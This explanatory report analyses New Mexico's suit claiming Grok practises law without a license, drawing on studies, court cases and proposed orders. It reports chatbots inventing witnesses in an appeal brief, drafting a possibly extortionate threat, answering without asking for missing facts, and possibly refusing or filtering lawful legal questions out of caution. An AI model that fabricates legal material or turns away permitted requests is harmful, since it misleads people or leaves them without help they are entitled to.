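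### The fact that the user leaves out

Exam questions and research tests also have an advantage over real life because whoever writes the question knows which facts matter. The tenant in *Cheng*, who overlooked his own agreement to pay for water, might not have mentioned it to a chatbot either.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many relevant facts people leave out when they describe a legal case. They asked 16 undergraduates in China, half of them law students, to read about a real civil case for two minutes. The students then described it from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the plaintiff, and asked whether they would win. The law students included 86.6 percent of the facts that mattered to the dispute and the others 68.1 percent, though their messages were of similar length.

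The researchers then gave three advanced models descriptions with essential facts missing. Only 4.2 to 7.3 percent of the models' answers mentioned that something was missing, and 34.4 to 41.3 percent simply predicted how the court would rule, whereas a competent lawyer would usually ask more questions first.

The study was small, and its participants were recalling a stranger's case. A real tenant knows her own case much better, though she may not know that a text message to her landlord could decide it. The study did not test Grok, and the models it tested answered under Chinese law.

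In the main part of the study, which used 432 real court judgments, Zhang and colleagues instructed ten models to ask for essential details before predicting the result. This generally improved the models' predictions, but they were still about 24 percent worse, on average, than when the models had the complete story from the start. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, often failed to recognize whether it had enough information.

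### What attorneys found in chatbots' advice

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues tested chatbots on situations in which nonlawyers had unlawfully given people legal help. They collected 65 court decisions on immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. From each, they wrote a first-person account of the victim's problem and three requests for the kind of help that the judge had called legal practice. They then ran these conversations on 23 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but did not test Grok.

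Under the original judges' standards, 58.4 percent of the 26,910 responses contained legal advice or other work reserved for lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3 percent for one of Meta's models to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models tended to have higher rates. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was 35.6 percentage points higher than the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between those releases, Anthropic stopped treating legal advice as a hazard in its published principles for Claude's behavior.

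These percentages are approximate, because an AI model classified the responses and agreed with the researchers somewhat less often than they agreed with each other. The requests were also designed to draw out forbidden advice, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But if New Mexico's courts adopted the same standard, every model in the study would have practiced law at least some of the time. The state would then have difficulty treating Grok as an exception, and Frieth's worry about the theory's effects beyond this lawsuit would be more serious.

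Whether a response counts as advice is a separate question from whether the advice is any good. To assess quality, Escher and colleagues had four attorneys each read ten of the conversations, in their own fields. Invented law was not the attorneys' main complaint. They objected more to the chatbots' failure to find out what was going on:

- In a car accident case, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries. The attorney said that clients tend to talk about broken bones and miss less obvious harm.
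- When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. They did not find out whether the owner could afford to keep the house or would do better to use the delay to sell it.
- In immigration cases, chatbots recommended forms but gave incomplete lists of the documents required, so an application could fail. One also asked for details such as arrests and visa overstays, which would have been confidential if the user had told a lawyer.
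- One of Meta's models wrote a threat to report an insurer to its regulator, which an attorney thought might count as extortion.

The attorneys liked some things about the responses, including the encouragement to seek help and the lists of places to find it. Across the whole study, 81 percent of responses suggested consulting a lawyer or legal aid group. That share fell after the first exchange in a conversation, typically by about 13 percentage points.

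New Mexico could use these examples to explain why legal work takes more than knowledge of the law. But the study has two weaknesses as evidence of harm. The conversations followed a script, so a chatbot that asked a good question got no answer before the next request. The attorneys also compared the chatbots' answers with proper legal work, not with what users would have done without a chatbot. For someone who can't get a lawyer, a mediocre answer may be better than none, or worse if it sounds so complete that they stop looking for help.

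A judge could reasonably suspect that Grok has the same faults, because it is the same kind of program and its users leave out the same kinds of facts. However, the rates in this study varied more than fourfold between models, so an average for other companies' chatbots is a poor estimate for Grok. To get a better estimate, the state's investigators could put the tenant's five questions to Grok, along with a few hundred others from legal aid offices, and have New Mexico lawyers grade the answers without knowing whether a chatbot or a person wrote them. In the lawsuit, the state could also ask xAI for its own tests and samples of real conversations.

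### People who go to court with a chatbot's help

Court records show what happened to real people, but usually not which chatbot they used. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterward, reaching 22.3 percent by the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

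The timing and the types of cases involved suggest that AI contributed to the increase in self-representation. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022. The later increase was largest in lawsuits that require a lot of drafting, which chatbots make easier. In Social Security appeals, where representatives work for capped fees and handle most claims, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell.

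To see how AI users fared, Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints that read as if a chatbot had written them. He scored each one on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how many words typical of AI writing it contained. He set the threshold for a high score using complaints from before ChatGPT, some of which also scored high. Among complaints not written on a court form, the excess of high scores over that baseline was 13.9 percent.

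| Self-represented plaintiffs' complaints after November 2022 | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. The difference in dismissals is probably real, but the difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. Flagged complaints were most common in the Tenth Circuit, which includes New Mexico, where they made up a third of the total.

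New Mexico could argue from this that chatbots give people false confidence. That may well be true, but there is another possible explanation for the numbers. If a chatbot makes it easy to file a complaint, more people with weak cases will file, and more of them will lose even if the chatbot improved each complaint. In the cases studied, plaintiffs with flagged complaints were more likely to be filing for the first time. If many more people file and the chance of winning stays about the same, more people will win in total.

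A randomized trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of tenants facing eviction and compare how many in each half kept their homes. Neither of the two studies of federal filings was randomized. The tenant would also be defending herself in a New Mexico state court rather than a federal one, probably against a much shorter complaint.

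Invented citations are easier to count. In October 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,199 court cases involving AI hallucinations, according to Escher and colleagues. Jezebel's *You Might Want to Check That Your Lawyer Isn’t Submitting AI Slop* had reported 1,332 a few months earlier. The total covers filings by lawyers and by self-represented people like Dela Torre. It leaves out filings whose errors nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many accurate filings chatbots helped to write. So the increase shows that courts are seeing more hallucinations, but it does not show that chatbots are becoming less reliable.

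In October 2023, William Johnson, then New Mexico's chief federal trial judge, found citations to nonexistent opinions and wrote that this seemed to be only the second time a federal court had dealt with the problem, GovTech reports. By May 2025, his successor had told lawyers and unrepresented parties that litigants in his court were using AI "with growing frequency" (Gonzales, 2025, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United States District Court*). State judges are working on separate guidelines for self-represented litigants, lawyers and court staff, according to News From The States.

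### A licensed lawyer and four invented witnesses

The most serious known case in New Mexico involved Stephen Aarons, a private attorney in Santa Fe who took on the appeal of Oscar Sandoval. Sandoval was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary," according to *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026).

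The brief Aarons filed with the state supreme court contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them supposedly police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two of the court's decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). Aarons admitted that he had not checked the brief before he signed it. At a hearing in August, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked him whether he read anything about what was going on in the world.

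On September 9, 2026, the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the Disciplinary Board, which investigates lawyers. A public defender had taken over Sandoval's appeal a week earlier. Aarons told Scarcella that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

Musk's companies can cite the case to show that a license does not guarantee careful work. Aarons had passed a bar exam and owed his client a duty of competence, but he still filed a brief with errors he could have found by checking the transcript for a few hours. Those errors came from ChatGPT, so the case is not evidence about Grok's accuracy. It does suggest that people much better equipped than the tenant to catch chatbots' mistakes can still miss them.

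The state can draw a different lesson from the case, which is that licensing helps courts hold someone responsible. Because Aarons was a lawyer, the court could order him to explain himself, punish him and start a process that could lead to him losing his license. His client, Sandoval, got a new lawyer. OpenAI was not a party to the appeal and faced no penalty. If Sandoval had represented himself and used a chatbot to write the same brief, the justices could have questioned only him about the invented witnesses.

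## What a court order could require and who would lose or gain

New Mexico's supreme court could punish Aarons but not OpenAI, whereas in the Grok suit the state is asking a court to give orders to the companies behind the chatbot. The state wants a permanent ban on the "unauthorized practice of law and medicine." If it wins, xAI's engineers will have to turn that phrase into instructions for Grok. Depending on how the court defines practice, they might add a sentence to some answers or switch Grok off throughout New Mexico.

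### Five ways to comply

The tenant in Albuquerque got her landlord's notice on a Wednesday. It demands $1,100, but she probably owes only $1,050. She has until Monday to pay. The table shows how much help Grok could give her under five possible orders, from least to most restrictive.

| What the order requires | What the tenant could get from Grok |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer | Answers to all five of her questions, with a warning that Grok is not a lawyer and may be wrong |
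| General answers only | The three-day rule, the weekend rule, the cap on late fees and a description of tenants' options |
| Referral of anyone with a legal problem | The phone number of a legal aid office or the courts' HelpLine |
| Refusal of all legal questions | Nothing about eviction law |
| Blocking users in New Mexico | Nothing on any subject |

A disclaimer would be the cheapest remedy to add, but it would address the deception claim better than the licensing claim. If the judge found that Grok practices law by drafting a tenant's answer to an eviction suit, an order requiring only a warning would allow the unlawful work to continue.

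The order limiting Grok to general answers matches the narrow reading of the state's theory and would be the easiest of the four stricter orders to defend against a free-speech challenge. Grok could tell the tenant that late fees may not exceed 5 percent of the rent, but she would have to calculate the $50 herself. It could also direct her to the official form for answering an eviction petition and explain what each part asks for, but not choose her defenses.

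xAI would find this order hard to carry out, because people mix general and personal questions in one conversation. It would probably need a second program to check each answer for personal advice. That program would not be perfectly reliable, and xAI would probably set it to block doubtful answers, so the tenant might not get even the weekend rule once she had mentioned her notice.

A referral helps the tenant only if someone responds in time. If she asks Grok on Saturday, a legal aid office may not call her back before Monday, her last day to pay. A good referral would at least include a warning that the deadline is short, but giving that warning would already be commenting on her case.

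If Grok had to refuse all legal questions, a tenant facing eviction would learn less from it than from her landlord's notice. It would also have to refuse a student writing about evictions and a lawyer looking for a statute. New Mexico's courts explain the three-day notice rule for unpaid rent on their own website, so the state would struggle to justify forbidding Grok to repeat it.

New Mexico has not asked for Grok to be blocked in the state, but xAI might block it there if the company considered every other way of complying too risky. A statewide block is technically feasible. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Education Week (2026) that Meta could probably identify users in New Mexico by their IP addresses, the numbers that devices use on the internet, and that this "works reasonably well enough." A block based on IP addresses would miss some residents and affect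 some visitors. New Mexicans would also lose Grok's help with everything else, such as cooking and computer code, in order to prevent answers about law and medicine.

### Why an order can't just repeat the law

The simplest order would only forbid the companies to practice law without a license. Lawyers call this an "obey the law" injunction. xAI could not tell from it whether Grok may count the days on the tenant's notice, and would find out only when the state asked the judge to hold it in contempt.

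Courts dislike vague orders because people should know what is forbidden before they face punishment for doing it. The federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. In 1967 the US Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding against a dockworkers' union because the order had told the union to comply with an arbitrator's award without explaining what that required. The federal rule doesn't bind a state judge in Santa Fe, but a vague order would be just as unfair there.

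An order to stop practicing law would be less clear to xAI than to a disbarred lawyer, who knows roughly what it requires because he used to have clients and an office. Grok has neither, and New Mexico's courts have refused for decades to write a general definition of the practice of law that xAI could follow.

Judges sometimes order a company to obey a law. Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that a Washington State court ordered Meta's "full compliance" with a law on disclosing political advertising. The judge has since paused the order while Meta asks the US Supreme Court to review whether the law is constitutional. But a disclosure law normally specifies what a company must disclose, so an order to obey it is much clearer than an order not to practice law.

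The judge in the Grok case could avoid vagueness by writing lists, as Rule 23-113 does for court employees. The list for Grok would need examples of borderline questions, such as the one about the tenant's deadline, and xAI would need a way to ask the court about new ones.

### What a Santa Fe court ordered Meta to do

The state's child-safety case against Meta is the best guide to how far a New Mexico court might go. Torrez filed it in the same district court in December 2023. Meta moved the case to federal court within two weeks, but it was back in Santa Fe by June 2024.

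In the first of the trial's two parts, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the risks of Facebook and Instagram. The judge told the jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the Unfair Practices Act and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

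Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, and ruled on August 6, 2026, that they were. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program. Biedscheid limited it to five years and reduced the amount further because other social media companies had contributed to the harm.

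He also told Meta to change its products for users in New Mexico. Among other things, Meta must:

- stop most push notifications to minors at night and during school hours
- limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined
- hide the number of "likes" from minors unless a parent agrees to show it
- prevent adults from messaging minors they are not connected with
- show a banner linking to safety information, once a month to adults and once a week to minors

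Meta must also "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized conversations between minors and its AI chatbots, and stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. Biedscheid was unsympathetic to Meta's surprise that people did not use chatbots as instructed, because he thought a company should expect misuse. The same reasoning would weaken any argument by xAI that its terms tell people not to rely on Grok for legal advice.

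A court in Santa Fe has already restricted what chatbots may write, and it did not discuss the First Amendment in its three paragraphs on the subject. But a sexualized conversation with a child is much easier to recognize than legal advice, and the state has a stronger reason to prevent it. The court's order therefore gives only modest support for an order restricting eviction advice.

### What the judge refused to order

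Biedscheid turned down several of the state's requests, and his reasons would help xAI. The state had asked for changes to the algorithms that determine what users see. He called those requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable," and thought the changes would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 by altering how content appeared. He also refused to appoint a child-safety monitor because the state had not said clearly what standards the monitor would apply. Meta has to report to the court twice a year instead.

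Like the request about algorithms, a request to stop Grok from practicing law is weak because it specifies a result without a way to measure it. It also concerns content more directly than a limit on notifications does. New Mexico could propose a precise list of forbidden answers, but that would make the order look even more like a restriction on speech.

Biedscheid let the nuisance claim against Meta go ahead despite Section 230 because it concerned the design of Meta's platforms, not other people's posts. Torrez can make a similar argument about Grok, but the comparison is imperfect because the licensing claim targets the content of Grok's answers more than its design.

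The judge also worried about regulating one company alone. He declined to impose strict age checks partly because young people would probably move to platforms outside the case. Similarly, a tenant whom Grok turns away can easily switch to another chatbot. She might be better off if that chatbot is more accurate, as most of Grok's competitors were in the Vals test, but the state would not have stopped unlicensed software from advising her.

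Biedscheid favored clear information in orders about a product's risks. He wanted Meta to show it to users instead of burying it on a website, and wrote that he was not asking for frightening warnings. A judge with the same outlook might require xAI to show New Mexicans a short notice about Grok's legal mistakes, with a link to the courts' self-help pages, and be much more reluctant to dictate Grok's answers.

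### Criticism and the expected appeal

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology news site Techdirt, thinks even these orders went too far. In *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager*, Masnick (2026) argues that judges lack the expertise to design software and don't understand the trade-offs. He thinks some of the orders compel speech and others suppress it. He also doubts the evidence that social media harms most children, and worries that a different judge could impose the opposite design.

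His argument is weaker than the headline suggests because, as he acknowledges, Meta had proposed many of the changes and had already made some of them. But he has identified a real difficulty for the Grok claim. If a judge gives xAI only a general command, the company won't know exactly how to comply, but a judge who writes detailed rules for Grok's answers is designing a product. xAI could ease this difficulty by proposing its own rules, as Meta did, although it may not want to while it denies that Grok practices law.

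Torrez called the Meta judgment "a blueprint" for other states, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health*. Meta said it would appeal, and the five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new features, which would apply only to children in New Mexico. An order against Grok could take just as long to affect anyone, and by then xAI would have replaced the models at issue in the trial.

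### How penalties could add up

Besides an injunction, the companies could also face large financial penalties. In October 2026 Torrez won a second, much larger judgment against Meta over misleading statements about users' data and the company's policies. The jury found that 26 statements were misleading and multiplied them by the number of New Mexicans who might have seen each one. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), this produced 43,899,720 willful violations in a state of about 2.1 million people.

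At $5,000 per violation, the penalty against Meta would have been about $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion and postponed a decision on an injunction. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes scholars who expect trouble for the state on appeal. Ormerod thinks the state's weakest point is the lack of proof that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suspects duplicate counting and asks how often the same company can dupe one person.

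The state could draw on the two Meta cases for very different ways to count violations. If a judge counted affected people, as the first jury did, Grok's answers to the tenant would amount to one violation, however many questions she asked. If the judge counted each statement and its audience, the answers to her five questions could amount to five violations and a total penalty of up to $25,000.

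The scholars' objections to the second method are weaker in Grok's case. The size of the audience for Meta's statements was an estimate, but each of Grok's answers went to a person who had asked for it, and xAI may have records of the conversations. Five pieces of legal work for one client also look more like separate acts than five showings of the same advertisement. The companies could still argue strongly that $5,000 is an excessive penalty for telling a tenant the correct late fee. Both Meta verdicts were under the Unfair Practices Act, so they don't settle how to count violations under the 2011 act on unlicensed practice.

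The size of the penalties could influence Grok's behavior more than the wording of an injunction. xAI earns very little from one answer about an eviction, so even a small risk of a $5,000 penalty would make refusing to answer safer.

### Who needs the answers

The Legal Services Corporation, which Congress created to fund legal aid for the poor, estimated in its 2022 "justice gap" study that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. They sought legal help for only about a quarter of these problems, and worry about cost was a common reason for not seeking it. About three-quarters of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in a year.

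Distance from lawyers is also a problem in New Mexico. A working group of the state supreme court reported in 2020 that a third of the counties had ten or fewer lawyers and that two had none. The tenant in Albuquerque has plenty of lawyers nearby, but an hour of a private lawyer's time would cost far more than the $50 she disputes.

A chatbot would not solve all of the problems in the 92 percent. Some of those people needed a lawyer to represent them in court, and others needed rent money more than advice. But much of what the tenant needs is information she could act on herself if she got it before Monday.

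Court records also understate how many people use chatbots for legal help. Cohen-Sasson could look for signs of AI writing only in complaints that people filed. A tenant who asks Grok about a late fee, pays the correct amount and keeps her apartment does not appear in court records, and neither does one who moves out because Grok wrongly told her she had no defense.

A restriction on personal advice would affect landlords too. A retired couple renting out one apartment may use Grok to prepare the three-day notice, while a company with a thousand apartments can pay a lawyer. Small landlords and unrepresented tenants would therefore lose some help under the order, and large landlords would barely be affected. Licensed lawyers might gain some clients, but probably few among people who could not afford them before.

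People and companies facing chatbot-assisted lawsuits, such as Nippon, would benefit most clearly. Judges and court staff would also spend less time checking for invented cases, unless people switched to another chatbot.

### When poor advice is worse than none

Someone with no lawyer can still lose by asking Grok, because people without advice don't always do badly. The tenant's notice gives her three days. Without a chatbot, she might borrow the money and pay on Friday, but she could miss the deadline if she trusted a wrong date from Grok.

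Bad advice from a chatbot can also lead people to reject good advice from a lawyer. Dela Torre allegedly consulted ChatGPT and then fired a lawyer whose advice was correct. For someone who already has a lawyer, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and that lawyer.

A made-up example shows how Grok's overall effect could depend on what tenants would have done without it. Suppose 100 tenants with a good defense against eviction ask Grok for help. Without it, 70 would have done nothing and lost, and 30 would have called legal aid and won. Grok helps 20 of the 70 win, but its confident tone leads 10 of the 30 not to call, and they lose. Overall, 10 more tenants keep their homes. If 70 would have called legal aid and 30 would have done nothing, the same rates of help and harm would have left about 15 fewer tenants in their homes.

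On these assumptions, Grok does more good where other help is scarce. In a county with no lawyers, for example, it is less likely to replace good advice, which is a reason for caution about a statewide ban. But the HelpLine serves the whole state, and the people with the least access to a lawyer may also have the most trouble noticing a mistake. New Mexico would have a stronger case if it could show how often Grok's users ignored or gave up help they could have had.

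The argument also supports some orders more than others. A disclaimer does little to help a tenant whose deadline Grok has miscalculated, but a referral beside the answer might prompt her to call legal aid. If Grok had to refuse her question, she would avoid a bad answer but also lose the chance of a good one. None of the five orders requires Grok to get the law right, which is what she needs most.

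### New York's bill on professional advice

Among bills elsewhere that would regulate chatbots directly, Gonzalez's New York bill, S7263, comes closest to New Mexico's theory because its first draft restricted chatbots' answers as well as false claims to be licensed. StateScoop reported that the state senate's Internet and Technology Committee approved the bill 6–0.

The bill specifies who is responsible for a chatbot, which New Mexico has to argue in court. Its restrictions apply to the chatbot's "proprietor," meaning anyone who owns, operates or deploys it. According to Perkins Coie, a company that only licenses the underlying technology to others isn't a proprietor. xAI would therefore be responsible for Grok on its own app, but not for a chatbot that a bank built with Grok's model and ran itself.

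The definition of "proprietor" on the New York State Senate's page also includes organizations and government entities. A legal aid group that set up a chatbot for tenants could be a proprietor, and so could a court that put one on its self-help website. These organizations are best placed to build a careful tool, but they have much less money than xAI to defend a lawsuit.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (March 2026) accepts that a chatbot with a fake bar number is a real consumer problem, but argues that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The criticism is fair, but much of the uncertainty comes from New York's existing rules, which supply the bill's standard. If a judge applied Kaplan's distinction in *Upsolve*, a chatbot could still explain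 eviction procedure to a New York tenant but could not tell her whether to fight the eviction. In practice, the bill would then resemble an order limiting a chatbot to general answers.

Dechert reported that the bill's original version let users sue for actual damages and recover costs and attorney fees if the violation was willful. The amended version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Dechert also contrasted the bill, which covers many professions, with narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee.

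The bill is not law. LegiScan still listed it as pending in the Senate Rules Committee in September. It would also need to pass the Assembly, which has its own version, and get the governor's signature.

### Supervised trials and changes to the rules

In 2020, Utah's supreme court started a trial, known as a sandbox, that lets approved businesses offer legal services under supervision that the ordinary rules forbid. Participants may have owners who are not lawyers, and some have used nonlawyers or software to help customers. They must report on their services and on complaints so that regulators can step in if customers are being harmed.

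The published reports from the first years showed roughly one complaint about harm for every several thousand services. This is encouraging, but New Mexico can't judge Grok's safety from it, because many of the businesses employed licensed lawyers and differed from ordinary law firms mainly in who owned them. Many harms also go unreported, since a tenant who loses her case because of bad advice may blame the judge or her landlord. Regulators would learn more if lawyers also checked a random sample of the advice.

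In 2025 a policy group run by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, which supports state judges and court staff, urged states to modernize their unauthorized-practice rules so that AI tools could help more people who have no lawyer. The institute belongs to a company that sells AI products to lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in the rules, though it would not obviously benefit from competition from Grok at no charge.

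In a supervised trial in New Mexico, xAI might apply to offer answers about evictions, and New Mexico lawyers would first test Grok on a few hundred real questions. The company would then give regulators samples of Grok's conversations, with users' names removed, and pay people who lost money because of Grok's mistakes. If Grok kept getting deadlines wrong, the regulators could suspend only its eviction answers.

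Under the current rules, a trial judge in Santa Fe who finds that Grok practices law can restrict or stop its answers but can't set up a program to license it, because only the state supreme court can decide who may practice law. Its Rule 24-101 already allows exceptions under the court's own rules, so the justices could create one for software without waiting for the legislature. An exception would also weaken the companies' free-speech argument that a chatbot has no way to qualify.
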